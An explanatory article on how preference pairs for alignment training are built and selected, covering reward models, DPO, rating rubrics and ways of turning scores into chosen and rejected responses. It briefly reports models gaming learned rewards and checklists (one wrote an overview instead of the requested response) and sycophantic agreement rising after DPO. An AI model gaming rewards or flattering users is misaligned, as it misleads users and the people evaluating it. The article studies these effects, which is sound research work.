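# Selecting preference data for alignment training by quality criteria such as reasoning and truthfulness

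## What preference pairs are and how a model learns from them

Preference data show which of two answers was judged better. Developers of large language models use them late in training to move a model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, judge to be good. Developers usually choose which questions to include, which answers to compare, who compares them and which comparisons to discard. They often base these choices on criteria, which are named qualities such as truthfulness, sound reasoning or following instructions. The data contain only the outcome of each comparison, not the reason for it, so a model may learn the criterion or something else that the winning answers happen to share.

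A language model starts out as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing an unfinished sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training typically comes next, and Lambert describes its contribution as largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

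### A preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, the prompt might be "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" One response is "No. The wall is very long but only a few metres wide, far too narrow to see from 384,000 kilometres away." The other is "Yes, absolutely! Great question!" A rater, which may be a person or a language model, chooses the first because it is correct. But the first response is also longer, gives a reason and has a flatter tone. The pair contains only the prompt, the responses and the label, so it does not record that the rater chose the first response for its correctness.

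A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for that model) and off-policy if another model did. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the SFT model writes both responses and human labellers pick one. It notes that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses came from some other model. When the original SFT model is unavailable, the paper addresses the mismatch between those responses and the new model by fine-tuning the new model on the chosen responses before preference training begins.

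### Training a reward model

The older way to use preference pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Developers often build one from the SFT model by adding a final layer that outputs one number. To get from pairs to scores they need a rule that connects the two, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results:

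$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The function $r$ gives each response's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

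The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the margin. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt would change no probability, so a score has no meaning by itself. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training report from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one public reward model over three public preference datasets. The chosen responses averaged 9.60 and the rejected ones 2.95 in HelpSteer3, compared with −4.23 and −8.41 in HH-RLHF. HelpSteer3's rejected responses therefore scored higher on average than HH-RLHF's chosen ones, but the researchers warn against ranking the datasets by these numbers.

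*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula: a single number determines preferences, only the difference in that number matters, preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and pairs are independent of one another and unaffected by who rated them. Real data often violate these assumptions. The single number is the most awkward one for selection by criteria, because it puts a true but curt response and a friendly but false one on the same scale without stating how much truthfulness counts relative to friendliness.

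Once the reward model exists, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the model's responses within the range where the reward model is accurate and prevents the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

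### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning of this kind involves several models and constant sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal, a high score with little drift from the reference. For any score function $r$, the model that strikes this balance best is

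$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of drift, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is very expensive, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair share the prompt, so it drops out when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

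$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive if the response has become more likely since then and negative if it has become less likely. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset.

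Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried. The log-ratio of the chosen response is +2, so the model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to produce it. The log-ratio of the rejected response is −1, so its probability has fallen to about 37 per cent of what it was. The difference is 3, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a scaled margin of 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.574$, or about 0.55.

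For each pair, a gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to $\beta$ times a weight, $\sigma(-\text{scaled margin})$. In the example, the weight is $\sigma(-0.3)$, about 0.43. The table compares this case with others, all with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Situation | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Scaled margin | Loss | Weight |
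|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The worked example | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Pair in the wrong order | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Both responses less likely | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Wide separation | +20 | −10 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate. The weighting is a drawback when the data is noisy, because a mislabeled pair looks just like one the model has yet to learn and keeps its high weight. In the fourth row, the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start, but the loss is no higher than in the worked example because DPO constrains the gap between the responses, not how likely each one is.

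DPO is less prominent in 2026 than it was. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, a post-training researcher, says leading recipes have mostly dropped it and moved preferences into the reward used in reinforcement learning. The recipe of Chang and colleagues fits that description. After SFT, it uses stages of reinforcement learning that start with checkable rewards, where a program can test whether an answer is right. A reward model learned from preferences appears only in the eighth and last stage, for open-ended quality that no program can check. They put it last because a learned reward is easy to game, and using it for less of the training limits the damage it can do.

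### Why any difference within a pair can be learned

The reward model's loss contains the difference between the two responses' scores, and the DPO gradient contains the difference between the directions that would make each response more likely. What the responses have in common therefore largely cancels, but neither formula distinguishes the difference the rater cared about from the others.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise in a simplified, linear model of DPO. It describes each response by a list of features and writes $\delta$ for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Each pair pushes the model being trained along $\delta$, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. For example, suppose the correct answer to a programming task is `max(xs)`, the largest number in a list. If the rejected response is `min(xs)`,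 the pair contrasts taking the maximum with taking the minimum. If it is `max(0, max(xs))`, both responses take the maximum, and the model learns only that the extra lower bound of zero is wrong. In the Great Wall example, $\delta$ would contain accuracy, but also length, the presence of a reason and the absence of exclamation marks.

These pushes add up over a whole dataset. If longer responses win more often than they lose, the model can learn to write longer responses, even if no rater was judging length. The pushes on length roughly cancel when wins and losses are equal. In all three datasets that Chang and colleagues examined, the chosen responses were longer on average, by a little in HH-RLHF (79 tokens against 73) and by a lot in Arena Human Preference (1,055 against 624). The raters may have preferred fuller answers rather than length itself, but a model trained on these pairs gets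 the same signal either way.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of fully open models, provides the most direct evidence that the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters, beyond the quality of the chosen response. The developers found that a reasoning model that had already been through SFT got worse when they trained it further to imitate responses from a larger model, Qwen3 32B. DPO improved the model when they used Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen side of preference pairs and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected side. The 32-billion-parameter version's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7.

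The labels for those responses came from the size of the model that wrote each one, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. No rater compared the responses individually. But large and small models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a likely consequence. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's claim whether or not it is right, more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs labelled by model size produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged, even though the size rule contains no instruction to agree with users.

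Experiments with damaged data support this. Cai and colleagues took incorrect programs written by small models and paired them, as rejected responses, with unrelated prompts. In a second version, they also shuffled the tokens of the code. Both versions still trained better students than gibberish of the same length did, so part of what the students learned did not depend on the specific error in each answer. The same work complicates the case for on-policy data. In all 18 configurations tested on code, rejected responses from a smaller model trained a better student than the student's own failures did. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a model's own failures sometimes being too similar to the correct answer for the student to learn much from the difference.

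### Where selection happens

A model learns from the differences between the two responses in each pair, so selecting data means controlling which differences the dataset contains. Developers can do this when they pick prompts, generate candidate responses, assign labels, or filter the finished pairs.

The prompts determine which abilities the comparisons can affect. For its reasoning model, *Olmo 3* drew 200,000 prompts from chat, mathematics, coding, safety and science collections, and removed any that matched its test questions. The prompts' effect does not depend on the labels. Chang and colleagues used only the prompts from preference datasets and had the model write its own responses, but coding and instruction-following still deteriorated when they trained on the HH-RLHF prompts without filtering.

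A label can only express a difference that exists between the candidate responses. If both responses to the Great Wall question had said yes, the pair could not have taught the model that fact, even with a perfect rater. Developers therefore look for candidates that differ in the quality they want to teach, either by sampling from many models or, as in *Olmo 3*, by pairing a response from a strong model with one from a weak model.

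Labels may come from people, from a language model used as a judge (as in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset), or from a fixed rule based on something like model size. A criterion such as truthfulness is most often applied during labeling, as a written instruction to the rater.

Filtering removes pairs after they are built, and much of it is simple cleaning. Chang and colleagues dropped examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, which cut HH-RLHF from 112,052 pairs to 75,815. Other filters treat the two sides of a pair differently. The *Olmo 3* developers screened the chosen responses for unsuitable topics and mentions of other companies' models but left the rejected ones alone, reasoning that a flaw on the rejected side may supply a useful contrast. They also observed that pipelines for preference data often favour wordy answers, so for their general chat model they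 added steps to reduce the length bias in the pairs.

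## How the criteria are defined in guidelines and rubrics

Raters work from written criteria, and the wording can change which response they prefer. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give the example of a shop that accepts returned electronics for 30 days. An LLM judge told to look for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent response that wrongly gives the limit as 60 days. They therefore treat one judge with two rubrics as two measuring instruments. The guidelines and rubrics behind the best-known datasets differ in how they define each quality, how much they leave to the rater's judgment, and which quality takes priority when two conflict.

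### Early guidelines for human raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare responses, and its instructions named three criteria: helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A helpful response follows the user's intention in clear language, without rambling. A truthful response contains accurate information and does not mislead. It corrects false premises, and if it is a summary, it uses only what the source text contains. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should say that she didn't, rather than "It's not totally clear."

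These criteria can conflict, and OpenAI ranked them differently at different stages. When contractors labelled training data, including the data for the reward model, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about". The researchers explained that putting these two first in training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse.

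The published excerpt of the instructions comes from the final evaluations, so it does not show the rule used for the training labels. Under that excerpt, the more truthful and harmless response is usually preferred. The more helpful response is preferred only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not high-stakes, as medical advice would be. For example, a full and useful plot summary that gets a film's release year wrong by one could rank above a single accurate sentence, but a response with a similarly small error in a medicine's dose should rank below an accurate one.

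OpenAI measured truthfulness instead of honesty because testing honesty would mean comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the right answer, and the researchers had no way to read that belief. They measured truthfulness by counting invented facts in tasks that supplied a source text and by using TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions. They acknowledged that these measures covered only a small part of truthfulness.

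Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the HH-RLHF data was collected. The researchers did not set out to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words for themselves. The workers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In a separate task they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. The researchers' own choices later matched the workers' about 63 per cent of the time.

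Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. But it did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. In these data, "honest" therefore mostly means that a response looked honest to a reader who did not check it.

### UltraFeedback and HelpSteer side by side

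UltraFeedback replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4 and the single choice with separate scores. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, gathered four responses to each of 63,967 instructions. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To steady the scores, the researchers supplied a written description of each level, showed GPT-4 all four responses at once and required a rationale. The scale for instruction-following distinguishes the goal of the task from its restrictions, such as a required style or format:

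| Score | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant | No alignment with the instruction |
| 2 | Partial focus | Addresses one aspect poorly |
| 3 | Partial compliance | Meets the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, or acknowledges both with slight deviations |
| 4 | Almost there | Nearly aligned, with minor deviations |
| 5 | Comprehensive compliance | Meets all requirements |

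Even with this scale, the judge has to interpret the wording. A judge could call a 55-word answer to a request for at most 50 words a "slight" deviation and give it a 3, or a "minor" one and give it a 4.

Argilla's *ultrafeedback*, the documentation of a labelling tool that follows the UltraFeedback template, includes scales for all four criteria. Its instruction-following scale matches the one above almost word for word. On its helpfulness scale, a correct and useful response scores 3, an accurate and extensive one scores 4, and an accurate and in-depth one scores 5. Once a response is correct, only more information or depth can raise its score, so a complete one-line answer to a simple question may never score above 3.

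*HelpSteer* (2023) again used human annotators, about 200 in the United States, who rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, following guidelines that defined every rating level. According to *ORBIT* (2026), a study of steering model behaviour without training, the dataset has 37,120 responses rated on a scale from 0 to 4. The table compares HelpSteer's attributes with UltraFeedback's criteria.

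| Quality | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the prompt asks | Instruction-following | No separate attribute |
| Accuracy | Truthfulness: grounded in the instruction and in real-world knowledge, without self-contradiction | Correctness |
| Expressing uncertainty | Honesty: knowing what one does and does not know, and expressing uncertainty | No separate attribute |
| Overall usefulness | Helpfulness: useful and correct answers | Helpfulness |
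| Clarity and consistency | No separate criterion | Coherence |
| Depth and amount of detail | Part of helpfulness | Complexity and verbosity |

HelpSteer's verbosity scale does not define either end as better, so users of the data must decide whether to prefer high or low scores. *ORBIT* treats lower verbosity as the goal. It also reports that an earlier method, MSRS, filters for responses with helpfulness above 2, coherence above 3 and verbosity below 2. A developer who wanted long answers could reverse the verbosity condition. UltraFeedback's helpfulness scale does not offer this choice because it already counts extra detail as an improvement.

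Criteria with different names may not measure different qualities. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer dataset. Correctness ratings therefore account for about 89 per cent of the variation in helpfulness, compared with about 73 per cent before, and filtering on either attribute would keep nearly the same responses. The correlation could arise because raters value correctness above everything else, or because their overall impression of a response influences both scores.

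UltraFeedback's criteria also shape the responses before GPT-4 scores them. Cui and colleagues gave each responding model a randomly chosen principle, so the responses differ in hedging and tone by design. Models given the honesty principle were told to mark uncertainty with words like "I guess" and "perhaps". Those given the helpfulness principle were told to write "positive, interesting, engaging" content, which is not part of the helpfulness scale in Argilla's version.

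### Where truthfulness, honesty and correctness come apart

Suppose a model is asked repeatedly for the capital of Australia and names Canberra half the time and Sydney the other half. Two of its responses form a pair, one true but overconfident and the other false but sincerely hedged.

| | "It is Canberra, without any doubt." | "I think it is Sydney, but I'm not sure." |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the facts (truthfulness, correctness) | Yes | No |
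| Conveys how sure the model is (honesty) | No | Yes |
| Score on Argilla's honesty scale | 5 | 2 |

The honesty scale can favour a dishonest response. An answer that is "correct and confident" scores 5, while one that is unconfident and entirely wrong scores 2. A judge who sees only the text can compare its tone with the right answer, but not with what the model knew. Cui and colleagues chose question sets with reference answers for honesty because they make it easier to judge whether the expressed uncertainty matches the accuracy. This tests whether confidence and correctness go together, which is related to honesty but can lead to the opposite judgement of a single response.

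Over many questions the scale does penalise bluffing, because a confident answer that is entirely wrong earns only 1. But it does not favour hedging either. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right, and assume that answers are either fully right or entirely wrong. A hedged answer earns 4 if right and 2 if wrong, and "I don't know" always earns 3. The average scores are

$$\text{confident: } 1 + 4p, \qquad \text{hedged: } 2 + 2p, \qquad \text{declining: } 3$$

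The confident answer has the highest average score when $p$ is above one half, and declining does when $p$ is below one half. At exactly one half all three are equal, so a hedged guess is never the single best choice. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time averages 3.8 if it sounds certain and 3.4 if it admits doubt. The scale reduces the disadvantage of admitting doubt somewhat by also giving full marks to a response that precisely acknowledges its own minor errors and possible mistakes.

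A model trained on people's choices can have a similar weakness. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing the answer. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but says that there are 270 electors and that 250 votes are needed to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward model scored the false explanation much higher. Its three most confident errors on this test all involved an admission of ignorance paired with a polished but misleading answer. The researchers had written the false explanation themselves, and its unfamiliar style may have contributed to the error. On the UltraFeedback-style honesty scale, the admission would score 3 and the false explanation 2, provided the judge noticed the mistakes.

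### Three meanings of "reasoning"

Neither dataset has a criterion named reasoning. In Argilla's version of the UltraFeedback rubrics, accurate "reasoning steps" count towards helpfulness, while logical errors count against truthfulness. "Reasoning" can mean a correct final answer, valid steps or a clear explanation, and a response can have one of these without the others.

Cui and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A guest arrives at a hotel at 5 p.m. and leaves at 10 the next morning. The hotel charges 1,000 pesos for 12 hours plus 70 for each extra hour, or 1,600 for 24 hours, and the question is how much the guest saves by paying for the extra hours. The stay lasts 17 hours, so the cost is 1,350 pesos and the saving is 250. One model miscounted the stay as 13 hours and arrived at 530, though the rest of its calculation follows from that step.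 A critique model trained on UltraFeedback's written feedback identified the mistake, described the rest as "detailed and understandable", and gave the response 6 out of 10, whereas a rater who checked only the final answer would have failed it.

A rubric can specify which meaning of "reasoning" applies. Roy and colleagues suggest replacing "shows good reasoning ability" with an observable description: the response identifies its assumptions, derives intermediate steps and draws conclusions that follow from its premises. This covers valid steps, but a response could satisfy it with a false premise and a wrong result. The size rule used in *Olmo 3* assumes that the larger model reasons better and does not specify any of the three meanings.

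### From general principles to checklists for each prompt

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) states its criteria as short written principles, which a model applies. The model first answers a prompt that invites harm, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and an LLM judge labels the pair by picking the answer that better fits a principle. These labels replaced human ones for harmlessness, though people still compared answers for helpfulness.

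A principle used this way needs no scale, because the judge uses it only to decide which response is better. It can be as short as "do not use offensive language", an example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026). The same sentence applies to every prompt, but the judge must work out what it means in each case.

In 2025 and 2026 many researchers wrote a separate rubric for each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) has a model write a list of yes/no questions about the response, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The questions should be objective, so that a judge can verify the answers, and atomic, so that each covers a single aspect of the response. These requirements matter because wrongly rewarding a bad response often does more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to reward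 a good one.

A checklist for the Great Wall question from the previous section might give a response 100 points for denying that the wall is visible from the Moon, 60 for giving a reason and 20 for staying under 50 words. These weights set how much truth counts relative to brevity. The accurate response earns all 180 points, while the cheerful "Yes, absolutely!" earns only the 20 for length.

These lists can come from people or from models. *Autorubric* (2026) uses a set of 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes/no criteria each. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a model write the checklist for a question about an image, given a reference answer. Before finalising the list, the model must confirm that the reference passes every essential item. This check prevents badly written items from penalising correct responses, but it is possible only if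 the reference is trustworthy.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents such checklists as an alternative to preference-based training, because they show which qualities produced a score. But a response can satisfy many items on a checklist without doing the task. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that models in early tests sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself.

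### Criteria learned from preferences

Researchers can also infer criteria from choices that raters have already made. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model proposes principles that might explain raters' choices, and the method keeps those that best predict the choices. Bell and colleagues object that raters can make the same choice for different reasons. In an example from HelpSteer2, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase in English. The preferred response is longer and asks what the two invented words mean. A model might infer that raters want more detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter response was "a little snarky" and dismissive.

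Their own method derives principles from such written reasons. They add general principles from a survey in which people described how AI should behave, because everyday comparisons rarely reveal a quality that current models already have. Serious but rare harms, for example, would hardly appear in the data. People preferred the resulting list of principles to one from Inverse Constitutional AI, although models trained on the two lists performed similarly on benchmarks.

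Roy and colleagues' PReMISE likewise learns a reusable rubric from preference pairs. For each pair, a model names 5 to 15 qualities on which the responses differ and scores both responses on each. The method then merges similar qualities. On UltraFeedback, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, from which it selected a rubric of 20 criteria. But people don't always want the qualities that often differ between responses. For example, length may distinguish many pairs while the longer response wins only half of them. The researchers therefore keep a criterion only if the chosen response scores higher on it than the rejected one in at least a set share of the relevant pairs.

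With this rule, judges' average accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent across four datasets. Most of the gain came from undoing harm caused by the original rubric, since the same judges did about as well with no rubric. Roy and colleagues tested three judges with two prompt formats each. Excluding one of the six combinations, in which the judge often gave no usable verdict without a rubric, average accuracy was 68.7 per cent without a rubric, 68.5 with the repaired rubric and 65.1 with the original.

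The rule assumes that a criterion is a poor measure of quality if people do not favour the responses that score well on it. This makes sense for length, but it is risky for truthfulness. Suppose a criterion requires links to lead to real pages, and the two responses differ on this in 200 pairs. Raters choose the response with working links in only 80 of them, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred dead links. The criterion then matches the raters' choices 40 per cent of the time, so a threshold of one half would remove it, even if the judge had checked every link correctly. Removing it would make the rubric better at predicting the raters' choices because the rubric would no longer penalise the dead links that raters wrongly preferred.

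The rule would probably keep a broad truthfulness criterion in most datasets. It is based on the overall share of wins, and the close match between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 suggests that raters usually favour answers they recognise as correct. The risk of dropping a useful criterion is greatest for things that raters cannot or do not bother to check, such as citations. Roy and colleagues exclude rubrics for objectives that should override preferences, such as minimum safety standards, and leave uses such as measuring data quality to future work. Dropping the links criterion is reasonable if the aim is to explain what raters chose, but the criterion's poor record is a reason to distrust the labels if the aim is to select data that teach truthfulness.

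In the same work, the researchers also repair criteria by rewriting them instead of dropping them. One model writes responses that try to score well on a criterion while violating its intended meaning, and another checks whether they succeeded. The researchers then tighten the wording, for example by capping the score at 2 if a response contains any verifiably false claim. The success rate of these attacks fell from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. The checking model makes mistakes, and human annotators judged 16 of the 22 responses it flagged to be real violations.

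Bell and colleagues use written reasons, but the problem remains because they also rank principles learned from comparisons by how well those principles predict people's choices. They select principles from their survey by how central each is among the participants' statements, so a widely shared demand for truthfulness could be kept even if raters failed to act on it.

### Separating general quality from the intended standard

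In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) defined their standard before building the data. Seven experts spent about a year creating Arabic and English data around principles from Islamic ethics, theology and law. They treated factual accuracy as a minimum requirement and applied the principles to reasoning and framing, including how a response should present disagreement among scholars. The experts formed 5,386 preference pairs, each matching an approved response, usually one they had written, with a model response they had judged unacceptable.

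They also had a language model, Gemma3-27B, rate the approved responses for general qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and completeness. They used low ratings only to send responses back to a team leader for another look, and did not treat the ratings as a measure of their standard. Filtering by rating would have changed the dataset considerably. The model rated 92.2 per cent of one team's responses "excellent", compared with 22.2 and 11.7 per cent for the other two. Keeping only the "excellent" responses would have removed about 88 per cent of those from the team at 11.7 per cent, which supplied most of the questions about the Prophet's life.

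Training on the finished data moved a model towards the standard, but most of the measurable effect came from imitating the SFT examples. Three senior experts compared responses without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model trained with the new SFT examples in 51.3 per cent of judgements and the baseline in 14.4 per cent, with ties or joint failures in the rest. Adding the preference pairs produced a smaller advantage, 28.0 against 20.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The experts had helped to write the standard, yet they often disagreed about individual responses. Their agreement across all comparisons was 0.142, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

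## How ratings become chosen and rejected responses

A rubric gives each response a score, but preference training needs one chosen response and one rejected one. Binarization turns the scores into such a pair and determines which response is chosen when each is better on a different criterion. UltraFeedback illustrates this well because its creators published every score and other developers have binarized them in different ways.

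### How UltraFeedback produces its scores

Cui and colleagues chose prompts with their four criteria in mind. For truthfulness, they took questions from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises. They added 10,000 instructions from Evol-Instruct, 10,000 from UltraChat and 20,000 from ShareGPT, all collections of chat prompts. The full set had 63,967 prompts, and most of the remainder came from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks.

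For each prompt, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Pythia-12B, and included some models in several sizes, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2-Chat. Models in one family tend to write in a similar style but differ in quality. The same style therefore appears in both chosen and rejected responses, so a model trained on the pairs is less likely to learn the style itself.

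The researchers put the randomly chosen principle for each response in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. They wrote one principle for each criterion, had GPT-4 write ten more like each one, and drew from the principles they had assigned to the prompt's source.

GPT-4 then rated the four responses together on the four criteria, which produced 16 scores per prompt. In a separate task, GPT-4 read each response without seeing the others, wrote a critique with advice on how to improve the response, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The overall score is therefore not a sum or average of the four criterion scores.

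GPT-4 judged the responses and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them. Four models were drawn for each prompt, so GPT-4 graded its own response on about 24 per cent of prompts. The GPT models received the highest average scores on all four criteria. These scores are consistent with the models' ability, but they could also reflect GPT-4's preference for their style.

### Rules for choosing a pair

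The simplest rule picks the response with the highest overall score. Zephyr-7B, a small chat model from Hugging Face, made this approach popular. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, took the highest-scoring response as chosen and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. They did not always reject the lowest-scoring response because random selection made the pairs more varied and the DPO objective harder. They describe using the highest "mean score", but Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, reports that they used the overall scores from the critiques.

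A second option is to average each response's ratings on the four criteria. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* describes this rule, which the company used for its model Notus-7B. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and a random response with a lower average becomes the rejected one.

Both rules keep only one pair per prompt, although four responses can form six pairs. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on 340,025 pairs from UltraFeedback, or more than five per prompt. Argilla later published a version of its dataset that keeps every rejected response alongside the chosen one.

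Developers can also set minimum thresholds, so that a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a low score on another. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026) applied thresholds to UltraFeedback's ratings in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*. For TruthfulQA prompts, they counted a response as correct only if it scored 5 on both honesty and truthfulness. For Evol-Instruct prompts, they required at least 4 on both helpfulness and instruction-following. They used these labels to test a statistical method for flagging incorrect responses, not to build preference pairs. A developer could use such thresholds to build pairs by choosing a response that passes and rejecting one that fails, but would get no pair from a prompt whose responses all passed or all failed.

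A minimum margin requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a set amount, because a narrow lead may be noise. Cui and colleagues applied such a rule to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which takes its labels from community votes, before adding it to their reward model's training data. They kept a pair only if one response's score was more than twice the other's.

The margin can also enter the training loss, so that close pairs stay in the data but count differently. For their reward model, Cui and colleagues used

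$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two responses' ratings, rescaled to at most 1. Suppose the reward model currently puts the chosen response 0.5 points ahead. The loss is about 0.51 if $m$ is 0.1 and 0.97 if $m$ is 1. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the judge saw a clear difference.

Some researchers prefer pairs with small margins. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* that a model learns little from an obvious comparison. They calculate the average and variance of the scores for each prompt's responses. With two responses, the variance is a quarter of the squared margin, so sorting prompts by either gives the same order. They exclude the third of prompts with the highest variance, then select the prompts with the highest average scores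 from the rest. A minimum-margin rule would discard many of the prompts that this method keeps. Neither rule depends on which criterion produced the difference in scores.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. A user asks for one paragraph on when and why the Berlin Wall fell. Response A is a full and well-organised paragraph, but it gives the year as 1991. Response B gives the correct year, 1989, but says little about the causes and runs to two paragraphs. A judge scores them as follows:

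| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Response B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |

Averaging the ratings makes A the chosen response, even though it is less truthful than B. Every criterion has equal weight, so A's two-point lead in helpfulness cancels B's two-point lead in truthfulness, and A's one-point lead in instruction-following gives it the higher average.

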